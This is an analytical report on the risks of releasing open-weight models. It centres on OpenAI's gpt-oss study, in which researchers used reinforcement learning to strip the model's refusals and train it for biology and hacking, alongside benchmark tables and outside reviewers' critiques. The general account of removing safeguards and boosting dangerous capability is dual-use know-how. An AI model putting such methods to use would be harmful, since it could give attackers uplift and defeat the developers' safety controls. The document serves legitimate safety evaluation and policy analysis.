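Refusals may be so easy to remove that more safety training would have achieved little, as a defender of DeepSeek could argue. That would be a reason to measure what the model can do without them. DeepSeek was well placed to do this because it had the computing power and, in making R1, had shown unusual skill at drawing new abilities out of an existing model.

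DeepSeek could also have made an argument about marginal risk. This would have been fairly easy for V3, because Llama 3.1 405B was already available and had similar scores on several general tests. It would have been harder for R1, which DeepSeek compared mainly with hosted models, above all OpenAI's o1. The strongest open reasoning model in DeepSeek's results, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8% for R1. R1 was therefore much stronger, at least in mathematics, than the models anyone could already download and retrain, and DeepSeek released it without estimating how much this might add to the risk. R1 also raised the baseline for later releases, including gpt-oss, which OpenAI compared with it.

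## gpt-oss in August 2025: OpenAI tests maliciously fine-tuned versions

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before releasing the weights, it tried to estimate what other people could turn the larger model into. It fine-tuned that model as a well-funded attacker might, once for biology and once for hacking, and published the results. Google had done something similar for the first Gemma but published no scores, and DeepSeek had released R1 without making such an estimate.

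### A principle from 2024

OpenAI explained these tests in the model card by quoting a comment it had sent to the NTIA's inquiry into open weights in March 2024. It had written that a rigorous assessment of open weights should test a reasonable variety of the changes malicious users could make to the model, including fine-tuning. In the original PDF of the card, OpenAI linked the quotation to the comment.

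In that comment, OpenAI (2024) gave two reasons for treating open weights differently from hosted models. Downloaders can expand a model's harmful abilities as well as its useful ones, and they can often remove its safeguards. OpenAI thought the loss of safeguards had "limited consequences" at the time, because it did not rate even its best models as especially risky. If a future model did pose severe risks, it wrote, making an open release safer might depend on strengthening defenses outside the model. It suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to such models and improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

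Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can deploy a model with High capability if safeguards reduce the risk enough. It did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a hosted model that it treated as High in biology and chemistry. But anyone who downloads gpt-oss can remove its safeguards, so if testing had shown High capability, OpenAI would have had little basis for publishing the weights.

In the model card, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI answered no to both. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model did not reach High.

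Most of the evidence is in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenAI published the same day. The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. They left out the framework's remaining category, a model's ability to speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was not close to High in that category and they doubted a little more training would change that.

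### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialised data on harmful subjects, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Limiting the attacker this way makes sense, because someone who could build an equivalent model would have little use for OpenAI's.

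OpenAI simulated a stronger attacker than Meta, Google or DeepSeek had described in any earlier release argument. It used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. By comparison, Gade and colleagues had needed less than $200 to remove the refusals from a Llama 2 model.

This attacker's budget, though, is not far below a developer's. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, which is a seven-figure sum like the attacker's budget. The attacker's main handicap is a lack of knowledge, data and experience, and it shrinks as developers publish their methods, as DeepSeek did with R1.

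METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, described a case that the attacker model leaves out. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own research and publish the new weights, which other people could then build on. Wallace and colleagues recognised that harmless scientific training can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product, but their estimate covers only what an attacker with the assumed resources could achieve.

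OpenAI defines a model as having High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. A novice could not carry out OpenAI's retraining, but could download a version that a skilled team had altered and shared.

### How OpenAI modified the model

Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, a copy of the weights saved shortly before OpenAI finished training the model. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

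OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly 0%. With mild adjustments to the training settings, the model kept its scores on general tests such as the GPQA science questions.

For the biology version, the researchers also trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because earlier work at OpenAI had shown that browsing raises scores on tests of biological risk. They added public and internal sets of biology questions to the training data, some of them prepared with experts. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. So the researchers used o3, OpenAI's leading hosted reasoning model, to plant errors in existing protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

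OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string of text. The challenges ranged from code-breaking to attacks on websites. The model had a terminal with standard security-testing tools and could browse the web. The researchers blocked sites that carried solutions, and they saw no cheating.

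Wallace and colleagues described the training only in general terms and kept the modified weights private so that attackers could not simply copy the method. This precaution is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the experiment exactly.

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues used four main biology tests:

- **Tacit knowledge:** multiple-choice questions whose answers are mostly known to people who have worked in the field or tried the procedure themselves.
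- **Gryphon Free Response:** long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release.
- **ProtocolQA:** short-answer questions about common published protocols. Each one contains a serious error and describes the failed result, and the model has to say how to fix it.
- **TroubleshootingBench:** 52 similar questions about protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that are not online. OpenAI added this test after outside reviewers commented on its plans.

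The study shows the scores as charts, which Paper Notes transcribed as percentages in its summary, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The last row gives OpenAI's human-expert baselines.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
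| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

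Removing the refusals greatly raised the score on Gryphon, where the unmodified model scored zero because it refused to answer. It made little difference on the other tests, and two scores fell. The questions on those tests look harmless, so the unmodified model was already answering them.

Browsing then added about eight points on tacit knowledge, where finding an answer may mean tracking down a paper's authors. The specialised biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points. So the biology scores rose mostly because the model became willing to answer and could search the web, and it seems to have learned fairly little new biology.

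The modified model remained well behind people at debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, compared with a median of 42% among 19 scientists with PhDs and a higher human baseline of 54%. On TroubleshootingBench, it scored 25.7%, while the estimated 80th-percentile score among 12 experts was 36.4%. o3 also fell short of the human baselines on both tests, but by less.

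The human baselines are less useful on the other two tests. Every model that answered the Gryphon questions scored at least three times as high as the experts, so that test no longer distinguishes worrying models from ordinary ones. On the tacit knowledge test, the verdict depends on which baseline is used. The modified gpt-oss scored below the experts' consensus score of 80% but well above 63%, which OpenAI gave as the 80th-percentile score for an individual expert.

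OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where some of Gopal's co-authors worked, on a set of external tests. They covered knowledge of dangerous pathogens, basic methods in molecular biology, and "world-class biology", meaning questions that only a small number of experts can answer. Paper Notes gives these scores, again as percentages:

| Test | Modified gpt-oss | o3 | R1 with browsing |
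|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 53.6 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
| Molecular biology | 48.8 | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| World-class biology | 47.9 | 54.8 | 43.1 |

The scores for R1 with browsing come from Perplexity's Deep Research product, which Perplexity had implied was built on R1. Modified gpt-oss averaged 50.1% over these three tests, and o3 averaged 50.4%. The study also included a virology test, and Wallace and colleagues described the two models' overall performance as similar.

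SecureBio's wider assessment, which included design tasks and manual red teaming, was more favourable to OpenAI's case. According to OpenAI, it found that the modified model remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

The specialised biology training did not help on SecureBio's tests. With browsing alone, gpt-oss scored 54.2% on human pathogens and 49.6% on world-class biology, slightly more than after the extra training, though the differences are small enough to be noise. The extra training produced small gains only on OpenAI's own four tests. The researchers had created practice questions that resembled one of those tests, so even these gains may overstate how much the model had learned.

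The researchers also checked whether limiting the biology in its training data had made gpt-oss safer. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and then compared them. The two models did about equally well in biology.

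Wallace and colleagues suggested that attackers may therefore get no quick gains from training gpt-oss on more biology. This is possible, but one comparison between two different models is weak evidence. If it is true, OpenAI's filter protected very little. Later research on stricter filtering was more encouraging.

### Why the hacking scores barely moved

The researchers held back the hardest, professional-level capture-the-flag challenges for the final test. They counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The training seemed to improve the score slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. According to the model card, the modified version scored 3 percentage points below o3.

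Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on five simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty. A model has to find weaknesses by itself and link several steps into a complete attack. No model, including o3, managed this unaided. The researchers expected that a human security professional could solve all five, though they had not tested this with any.

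The changes that had raised the biology scores helped little with the hacking tasks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped either. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing found useful information only 4% of the time.

Most of the model's failures came from managing time badly, making mistakes with tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred security exercises did not fix these problems.

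That explanation is only partly reassuring, because better general training can fix the weaknesses it describes. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that scores for OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November.

The researchers also tried to improve the hacking version by training it on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3 and by having it propose several next steps and pick the best one. Neither method raised its score by more than four percentage points.

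An attacker can also simply keep trying. The researchers estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, using this formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α (alpha) adjusts for similarity between attempts. α would be 1 if every attempt were independent. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake has a lower α and gains less from each retry. If p were 5%, a model would need about 27 independent attempts to reach a pass@k of 75%, or about 730 attempts if α were 0.5.

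Fitting the formula to the actual scores gave 367 attempts, an estimate Wallace and colleagues called naive. Needing that many attempts protects some targets more than others. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine could run a model 367 times without anyone noticing. Hundreds of failed attempts on a bank's live system would be much more likely to set off an alarm.

### Differences between the study and the model card

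The study's scores come from the near-final checkpoint, while the model card's come from the release version. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the two had similar capabilities but that the numbers are not exactly comparable. This is probably a minor problem, because the last stage of training would have to change the model a great deal to turn a reassuring result into an alarming one.

The two documents also differ on some results. In the study, modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge. In the model card, o3 was the best model on that test, and the transcribed chart also puts it slightly ahead, but a gap that small hardly matters. In the model card, no model solved a cyber range even with hints, while in the study all models scored zero "unless they were given hints". In both, no model succeeded unaided, which was the main measure.

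### The absolute argument

OpenAI's argument about absolute risk runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's fine-tuning brought out about as much dangerous capability as the assumed attacker could.
2. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3.
3. o3 is below High capability.
4. The modified gpt-oss is therefore below High capability too.

OpenAI's argument is better than Google's for Gemma 3, which relied on tests of a stronger model that Google did not name. OpenAI named the stronger model, removed its refusals for the biology tests, and showed many of the results side by side.

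The claim that the fine-tuning brought out nearly everything the model could do is the hardest to establish. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it covered cryptography puzzles well but included no real-world "zero-day" flaws, which the software maker does not yet know about. Their tools were also simple, while other researchers had improved results by dividing the work among several agents.

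They also did no additional pretraining, such as on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. This omission could matter most in biology, because many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model facts.

The study's title refers to "worst-case" risks, but OpenAI wrote in the model card that its capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better tools or training could raise them substantially. A lower bound cannot show that a model is safe, so the results are best read as a good estimate of what a strong team could do with 2025 methods in a limited time.

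Some evidence suggests that the estimate is not far off. The researchers tried several low-effort ways to improve the model's performance, and almost none worked. In biology, for example, taking the most common of many answers to a question did not raise the scores. But these were variations on methods OpenAI already knew, and DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 had shown how much a new method can add.

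The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on the protocol tests, by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench. But the two scored about the same on tacit knowledge and Gryphon, and the modified gpt-oss scored higher on two of the three SecureBio tests above. The statement that it scored below o3 is therefore too strong as a general claim. "No more capable than o3 overall" would be accurate, and the argument would still work if o3 were comfortably below the High threshold.

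By OpenAI's account, o3 was well below the High threshold in cybersecurity. In biology it was much closer. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using, all except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for rating o3 below High therefore rested on one kind of task, debugging protocols. If a later method taught gpt-oss to do that as well as it answers other questions, OpenAI's absolute argument might no longer hold.

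Outsiders cannot tell how large the margin below the threshold was. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not share them. Wallace and colleagues described the decision as a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. Readers can compare gpt-oss only with o3 and have to take o3's rating on trust, though OpenAI may well have applied a strict standard.

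Even with a published threshold, these tests would not directly measure the harm OpenAI is worried about. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for steps that tend to stop people from making a weapon. A model that cannot debug a protocol on paper will probably be of little help in a laboratory, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. But High capability depends on what novices can do with a model's help, and the study contains no trial with novices. Meta had run human trials for Llama 3.1, though without training the model to be dangerous. Neither company published a trial in which people used a maliciously fine-tuned model.

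### The marginal argument

OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than it had in its earlier releases, because it would have little power to intervene once the weights were out. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone can already download capable open models, such as DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.
2. On most biology tests, at least one of those models scores close to gpt-oss.
3. OpenAI did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools, so an attacker could probably get more out of them than the scores suggest.
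4. Releasing gpt-oss therefore adds little biological risk.

OpenAI was inconsistent about which version of gpt-oss the other models came close to. It wrote in the model card's introduction that they nearly matched the maliciously fine-tuned version on most tests. Later in the card it compared them with "gpt-oss-120b", and Wallace and colleagues compared them with the published model, without browsing. OpenAI's argument depends on the stronger claim, about the fine-tuned version, because the exercise was meant to look beyond the published model.

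The scores support the stronger claim on two of the four main tests. Modified gpt-oss was one point ahead of Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and behind two of its three rivals on Gryphon. On ProtocolQA it was four points ahead of R1-0528, a result Wallace and colleagues called "slightly better".

On TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned model scored seven points higher than the best rival. The gap was only about four questions out of 52, but it was statistically significant. The unmodified model's lead was also significant. The result is awkward for OpenAI because the test's protocols are not online and its questions draw on practical laboratory experience. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add "a small amount" of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

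The unequal treatment of rival models mostly supports OpenAI's conclusion. Modified gpt-oss had extra training and a browser, while the others had neither in the four main tests. The gap would probably have narrowed if R1 had been given both. SecureBio's tests suggest how much browsing alone can help. R1 scored 26.7% on world-class biology without it, according to Paper Notes, and the Perplexity product scored 43.1%. Modified gpt-oss was still three to five points ahead of that product on average.

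OpenAI's study did not measure what malicious fine-tuning would do to R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3, so it does not compare the worst case for gpt-oss with the worst case for its rivals. gpt-oss may respond better to OpenAI's training methods than other companies' models would. The scores are also uncertain by several points, which makes small differences between models hard to detect.

Test scores also don't measure how practical a model is to modify. Wallace and colleagues listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors they had not considered. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre processor, while R1-0528 has nearly six times as many parameters and needs several. As with Gemma 4 later, the smaller model may add more risk than its scores suggest, because more people can afford to retrain it.

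Finally, the marginal argument covers only biology. In cybersecurity, the study compared gpt-oss only with o3, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, so it does not show what gpt-oss added to the hacking tools people could already download. OpenAI relied on the absolute argument there, which was fairly well supported because every model failed every cyber range.

### How Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 changed the baseline

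When OpenAI began the comparison, it regarded R1-0528 as the main open rival. Partway through, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, respectively. OpenAI added both models to the comparison, but they came out too late for SecureBio's tests. OpenAI wrote in the model card that these two had progressed so far that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

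The transcribed scores suggest that the new models had a smaller effect, strengthening the case mainly on tacit knowledge, one of the four tests. Modified gpt-oss led R1-0528 by seven points on that test but led Kimi K2 by only one. R1 was already ahead of modified gpt-oss on Gryphon. It also remained the best rival on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, so the new models did not narrow the gap on those two tests.

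Even so, a marginal argument depends heavily on timing. OpenAI's weights did not become safer as other companies published theirs, but the same model would have looked like a larger step forward if OpenAI had finished a month or two earlier. From 5 August, gpt-oss was also part of the baseline that the next developer could cite.

### How many small steps can cross a threshold

Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually raise capability to High or even Critical, the framework's top level, though no single release raised it by much.

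Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks High capability, and the best open model scores 40. Every developer follows the rule that it may publish a model scoring no more than three points above the best open model already available. The next releases score 43, 46, 49, 52, 55, 58 and 61. Each developer has followed the rule, but the seventh model is over the threshold. If the scores are uncertain by four points either way, as many of OpenAI's were, each developer could also truthfully say that its model was within the margin of error of the previous one.

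A fixed limit of 60 would stop the seventh release. But if malicious fine-tuning adds five points to any of these models, the fifth, which scores 55 when its developer publishes it, would reach 60 after an attacker retrained it. A developer that tested only the published versions would approve both the fifth and sixth models and could not recall either. To stop in time, developers need both the fixed limit and a test of a modified version.

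OpenAI used both for gpt-oss, which is the main reason its argument for release was stronger than the earlier ones. But it kept its threshold private, so nobody outside the company could tell how far along such a series gpt-oss was.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High capability. Developers would then need new ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and society would need better defences against biological and cyber threats. OpenAI had also told the NTIA that society would need such defences in 2024, when it still thought the problem lay in the future.

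## How outside reviewers judged the gpt-oss study

OpenAI let three outside reviewers criticise its fine-tuning method before finalising it. They were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has co-written studies of language models exploiting software flaws. Their comments led to better training data and an additional biology test. But METR could not check OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High capability, because OpenAI did not share the criteria it had used.

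### What the reviewers saw

According to OpenAI, the reviewers read an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and questioned the authors for an hour. METR also received transcripts of the tests. The results at that stage came from o4-mini, a hosted model on which OpenAI had already tried malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' comments into account, and METR read the published study to see what had changed.

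OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would help bring out dangerous capabilities or add a useful test, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. These limits probably ruled out a trial with novices, which the study lacked. METR did not attempt an overall assessment of the model's capabilities or consider whether OpenAI should release the weights.

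OpenAI also did not ask METR about attackers or companies with more resources than the study assumed, such as the biology start-up in METR's example. The start-up could publish a retrained version under the model's Apache 2.0 licence without intending any harm. This is one of the more plausible ways for a novice to get a more dangerous version, and the reviewers' comments do not cover it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outsiders to review its methods rather than run their own experiments. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and expertise for malicious fine-tuning on this scale, so outsiders repeating it would probably have learned little about the worst case.

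This is a good reason not to ask METR to repeat the training, but testing the finished versions takes far less computing power, so it is a weaker reason not to let more outsiders do that. SecureBio tested a modified version in biology, but the model card describes no outside test of the hacking version. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had also invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a model without refusals and judge how much it would help a novice. OpenAI did not describe such a panel for gpt-oss.

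### Why the counts differ

OpenAI reported that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and called six of its own urgent. OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of METR's 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight:

| METR's recommendations | Urgent, made | Urgent, implemented | All, made | All, implemented |
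|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out more capability | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | 17 | 8 |

The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI lists this request among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers it only partially addressed and gives no credit for it in the table.

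The other figures are less consistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. But if METR marked six of the 12 urgent ones, SecureBio and Kang marked the other six, one more than they made. Perhaps the reviewers' lists overlapped and OpenAI merged similar items, in which case another reviewer could have marked an item as urgent that METR had ranked lower. OpenAI's appendix also lists ten implemented items, not 11, though one seems to combine two requests.

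These discrepancies are small and don't suggest that OpenAI was hiding anything. More importantly, METR's row for additional tests shows that OpenAI carried out only two of six. METR does not say what the other four were. OpenAI later wrote that it had given its reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt, and METR confirms receiving them. But the model card gives reasons only for the three urgent ones, so the public cannot judge OpenAI's reasons for the other eight.

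### METR's six urgent requests

METR asked OpenAI to do the following:

1. Check that the scores on ProtocolQA, the test of debugging published laboratory protocols, were reliable. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran all the models again.
2. Fine-tune the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI added the protocols in which o3 had planted errors.
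3. Plot how scores in biology and hacking change when the model can use more computing power at test time. METR found such a plot for one biology test. The study also plots success on hacking challenges against the number of attempts.
4. State how much computing power, expertise and data a low-resource attacker would have. OpenAI described its assumed attacker in the study.
5. Report how often the model refused before and after the training, and separate refusals from failures of ability. OpenAI published scores for a version that had only had its refusals removed.
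6. Give clear criteria for High capability, with a justification for them and for including ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measured a skill the other tests could not, but did not publish the criteria.

METR counted the first five requests as implemented. The requests about ProtocolQA were probably the most valuable, because so much of OpenAI's case depended on the models being weak at debugging protocols. The models remained weak at this even after training aimed at improving it, which makes the result more convincing than it would have been without the review.

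METR's assessment of how the study handled low-resource attackers was generous, since the study's attacker can spend a seven-figure sum on computing. In its appendix, OpenAI deferred estimating what an attack would cost. Readers therefore learn roughly what a well-funded attacker could achieve, but not how much of that a small group could do for $10,000.

### The urgent requests OpenAI declined

OpenAI rejected three recommendations that reviewers had marked as urgent. It did not say who made them, but METR considered all six of its own urgent requests at least partially addressed, so SecureBio or Kang presumably marked these three as urgent.

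One reviewer wanted OpenAI to run every test with best-of-N, which means producing several answers or next steps and choosing the best. OpenAI replied that it had already run some such experiments and expected little gain from repeating all the tests. Its results partly support this, since the method improved hacking performance by less than four percentage points. But Wallace and colleagues also listed a form of best-of-N among the techniques that might have improved performance. Skipping a known technique because it will probably add little leaves an avoidable gap in a worst-case estimate.

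Another request was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI agreed that the test had limitations but said that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were outside the scope of this release. OpenAI also had an interest in keeping ProtocolQA, since its case would have been weaker without one of the few tests on which the models clearly fell short of experts. Still, the test seems worth keeping, because a novice who cannot work out why an experiment failed will probably not get far. The models also trailed experts on OpenAI's new TroubleshootingBench, which makes the conclusion less dependent on ProtocolQA.

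The remaining request concerned attackers who might put most questions to a strong hosted model and turn to gpt-oss only when that model refused. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to score hosted models with refusals counted as zero, then see how much an open model's answers would add. OpenAI answered that hosted models rarely refuse questions in its tests, except in Gryphon, the test about creating biological threats, so the comparison would show little.

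That is correct, but it also reveals a weakness in the tests. Most of their questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so hosted models answer them too. Open models are particularly useful to attackers because they can be made to answer everything, and tests whose questions few models refuse cannot measure how much that helps.

### The unpublished criteria for High capability

METR's main remaining objection was to how OpenAI concluded from test scores that gpt-oss was below High. When METR first asked for the criteria, OpenAI pointed to its holistic process. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published study, OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds fixed before it saw the results. It did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

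The scores cannot settle the matter without those criteria. In the model card's five biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat the human baselines on long-form questions and virology but fell short on the two tests of debugging protocols. On the tacit knowledge test, it beat one expert baseline but not the other.

If a model has to beat the experts on all five tests to count as High, gpt-oss was clearly below that level. If three out of five is enough, its classification depends on which tacit knowledge baseline OpenAI uses, and with the lower one gpt-oss would have reached High. Comparing it with o3 does not resolve this, because o3 scores on the same side of every baseline as gpt-oss.

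OpenAI has published part of what an outsider would need. It gives the human baselines and calls the one for TroubleshootingBench an "indicative threshold", but it does not explain how it combines the tests or how far other considerations can outweigh them.

There is a case for using judgement. Gryphon, for example, is too easy for current models, so a rule that gave it much weight could rate almost all of them High. METR acknowledged that the Preparedness Framework allows for holistic judgement. But OpenAI could publish the thresholds and explain any departure from them, because setting thresholds in advance does little to reassure anyone else if OpenAI can depart from them privately.

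METR suggested that developers should ideally publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise, it said, they could update the thresholds regularly if they showed each version to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. This request was modest, since OpenAI had asked METR to judge only whether the criteria were clear, not whether they were right. In a related point about open-weight models in general, Casper and colleagues argued that developers need to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

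In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the reviewers had identified gaps relevant to its decision and that these "were addressed". According to METR, the most important gap was only partly addressed.

### Limits on the reviewers' independence

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to get OpenAI's approval for its post. It disclosed this at the top of the post and wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

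METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request. In discussing the criteria for High capability, METR had mentioned differences between the early draft and the published study, and OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The passage concerned the point on which METR and OpenAI disagreed, and readers cannot tell whether OpenAI had written more about its criteria in the draft, or something different. The passage may still have been unimportant, and companies have ordinary reasons to keep drafts private.

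Sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November show how such agreements can work. They require outside assessors to get written approval before publishing and to keep what they learn from unreleased models confidential. Anyone can publish results from the released gpt-oss, but OpenAI never released the maliciously fine-tuned versions. Under terms like these, an assessor who had tested those versions would still need permission to publish the results, which are the most important evidence about modified-model risk.

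OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on what they find. SecureBio also ran some of the study's biology tests, so it was better informed than an ordinary reviewer but less detached.

METR's review still has value. METR publicly named the request that OpenAI had not fully met and reported that OpenAI had removed a passage, which suggests that METR was not trying to please the company. But METR did not itself conclude that gpt-oss was below High capability. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had asked the experts to "review and validate" its method, and readers could easily mistake that for an endorsement of the result.

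### Peer review at ICLR

After peer review, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, accepted the study as a poster for its 2026 meeting. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of valid submissions and 39% of those that were not withdrawn or rejected at the outset. Acceptance is therefore a mark of the study's quality as research, but the conference does not judge whether a company was right to release a model.

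On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that hosts its reviews, had exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs, the academics who oversee the reviews. It then reassigned area chairs and returned that year's reviews to an earlier state, so the scores on record may not show whether authors' replies changed a reviewer's mind.

Wallace and colleagues ended the abstract of their August 2025 version by stating that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the conference version, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited. The new claim, which is about marginal rather than absolute risk, is better for a research paper because other researchers can use the scores to dispute it.

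### Praise and doubts from other researchers

Other researchers gave their opinions within days of the release, before anyone had had time to repeat the experiments. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), a writer on AI, collected several, mostly from social media, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited OpenAI with fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback, and sharing which recommendations it had adopted. He did not always understand its reasons for declining the others. He also complained that OpenAI had once committed to testing all its frontier models this rigorously, had not kept the commitment, and had then quietly removed it. Mowshowitz agreed that safety testing should include fine-tuning for hosted models too, and considered it mandatory for open ones.

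David Manheim, who generally opposes publishing the weights of frontier models, thought OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as possible", but called this a very low bar. He reasoned that gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to an attacker than models already available without monitoring, which he thought could enable bioterrorism. This supports OpenAI's marginal argument but is hard to reconcile with its absolute one, because if the existing open models are that dangerous and gpt-oss is about as capable, then gpt-oss is dangerous too.

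Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI using both a fixed threshold and a comparison with other models, provided that a bad result would have stopped the release. He was less persuaded by the comparison, because he thought one biology chart might show a substantial jump over earlier open models, and because gpt-oss was much smaller and cheaper to run than the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Like Wallace and colleagues, he worried about a series of small steps, although he accepted that one step matters less if other companies will release stronger models anyway. He mistakenly thought OpenAI had again compared gpt-oss with Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 in the hacking tests, when it had used only o3.

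Mowshowitz nevertheless called the release a huge mistake because he expected Chinese companies to train their own models on gpt-oss's reasoning and to work out some of OpenAI's methods from it. The study did not cover this risk. One reader replied that companies such as Alibaba already had better models and would gain nothing from copying an unreliable one.

Several users quoted in the post complained instead that gpt-oss was too poor a model to be dangerous. They said it knew little about the world and often made things up. OpenAI's own tests support this description. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Such a model could mislead a novice at a crucial step, so its scores on biology tests may overstate the risk. Wallace and colleagues listed hallucination among the factors they had left out.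 This is only limited reassurance, though, because an attacker can connect the model to a search engine, as OpenAI did in its own tests.

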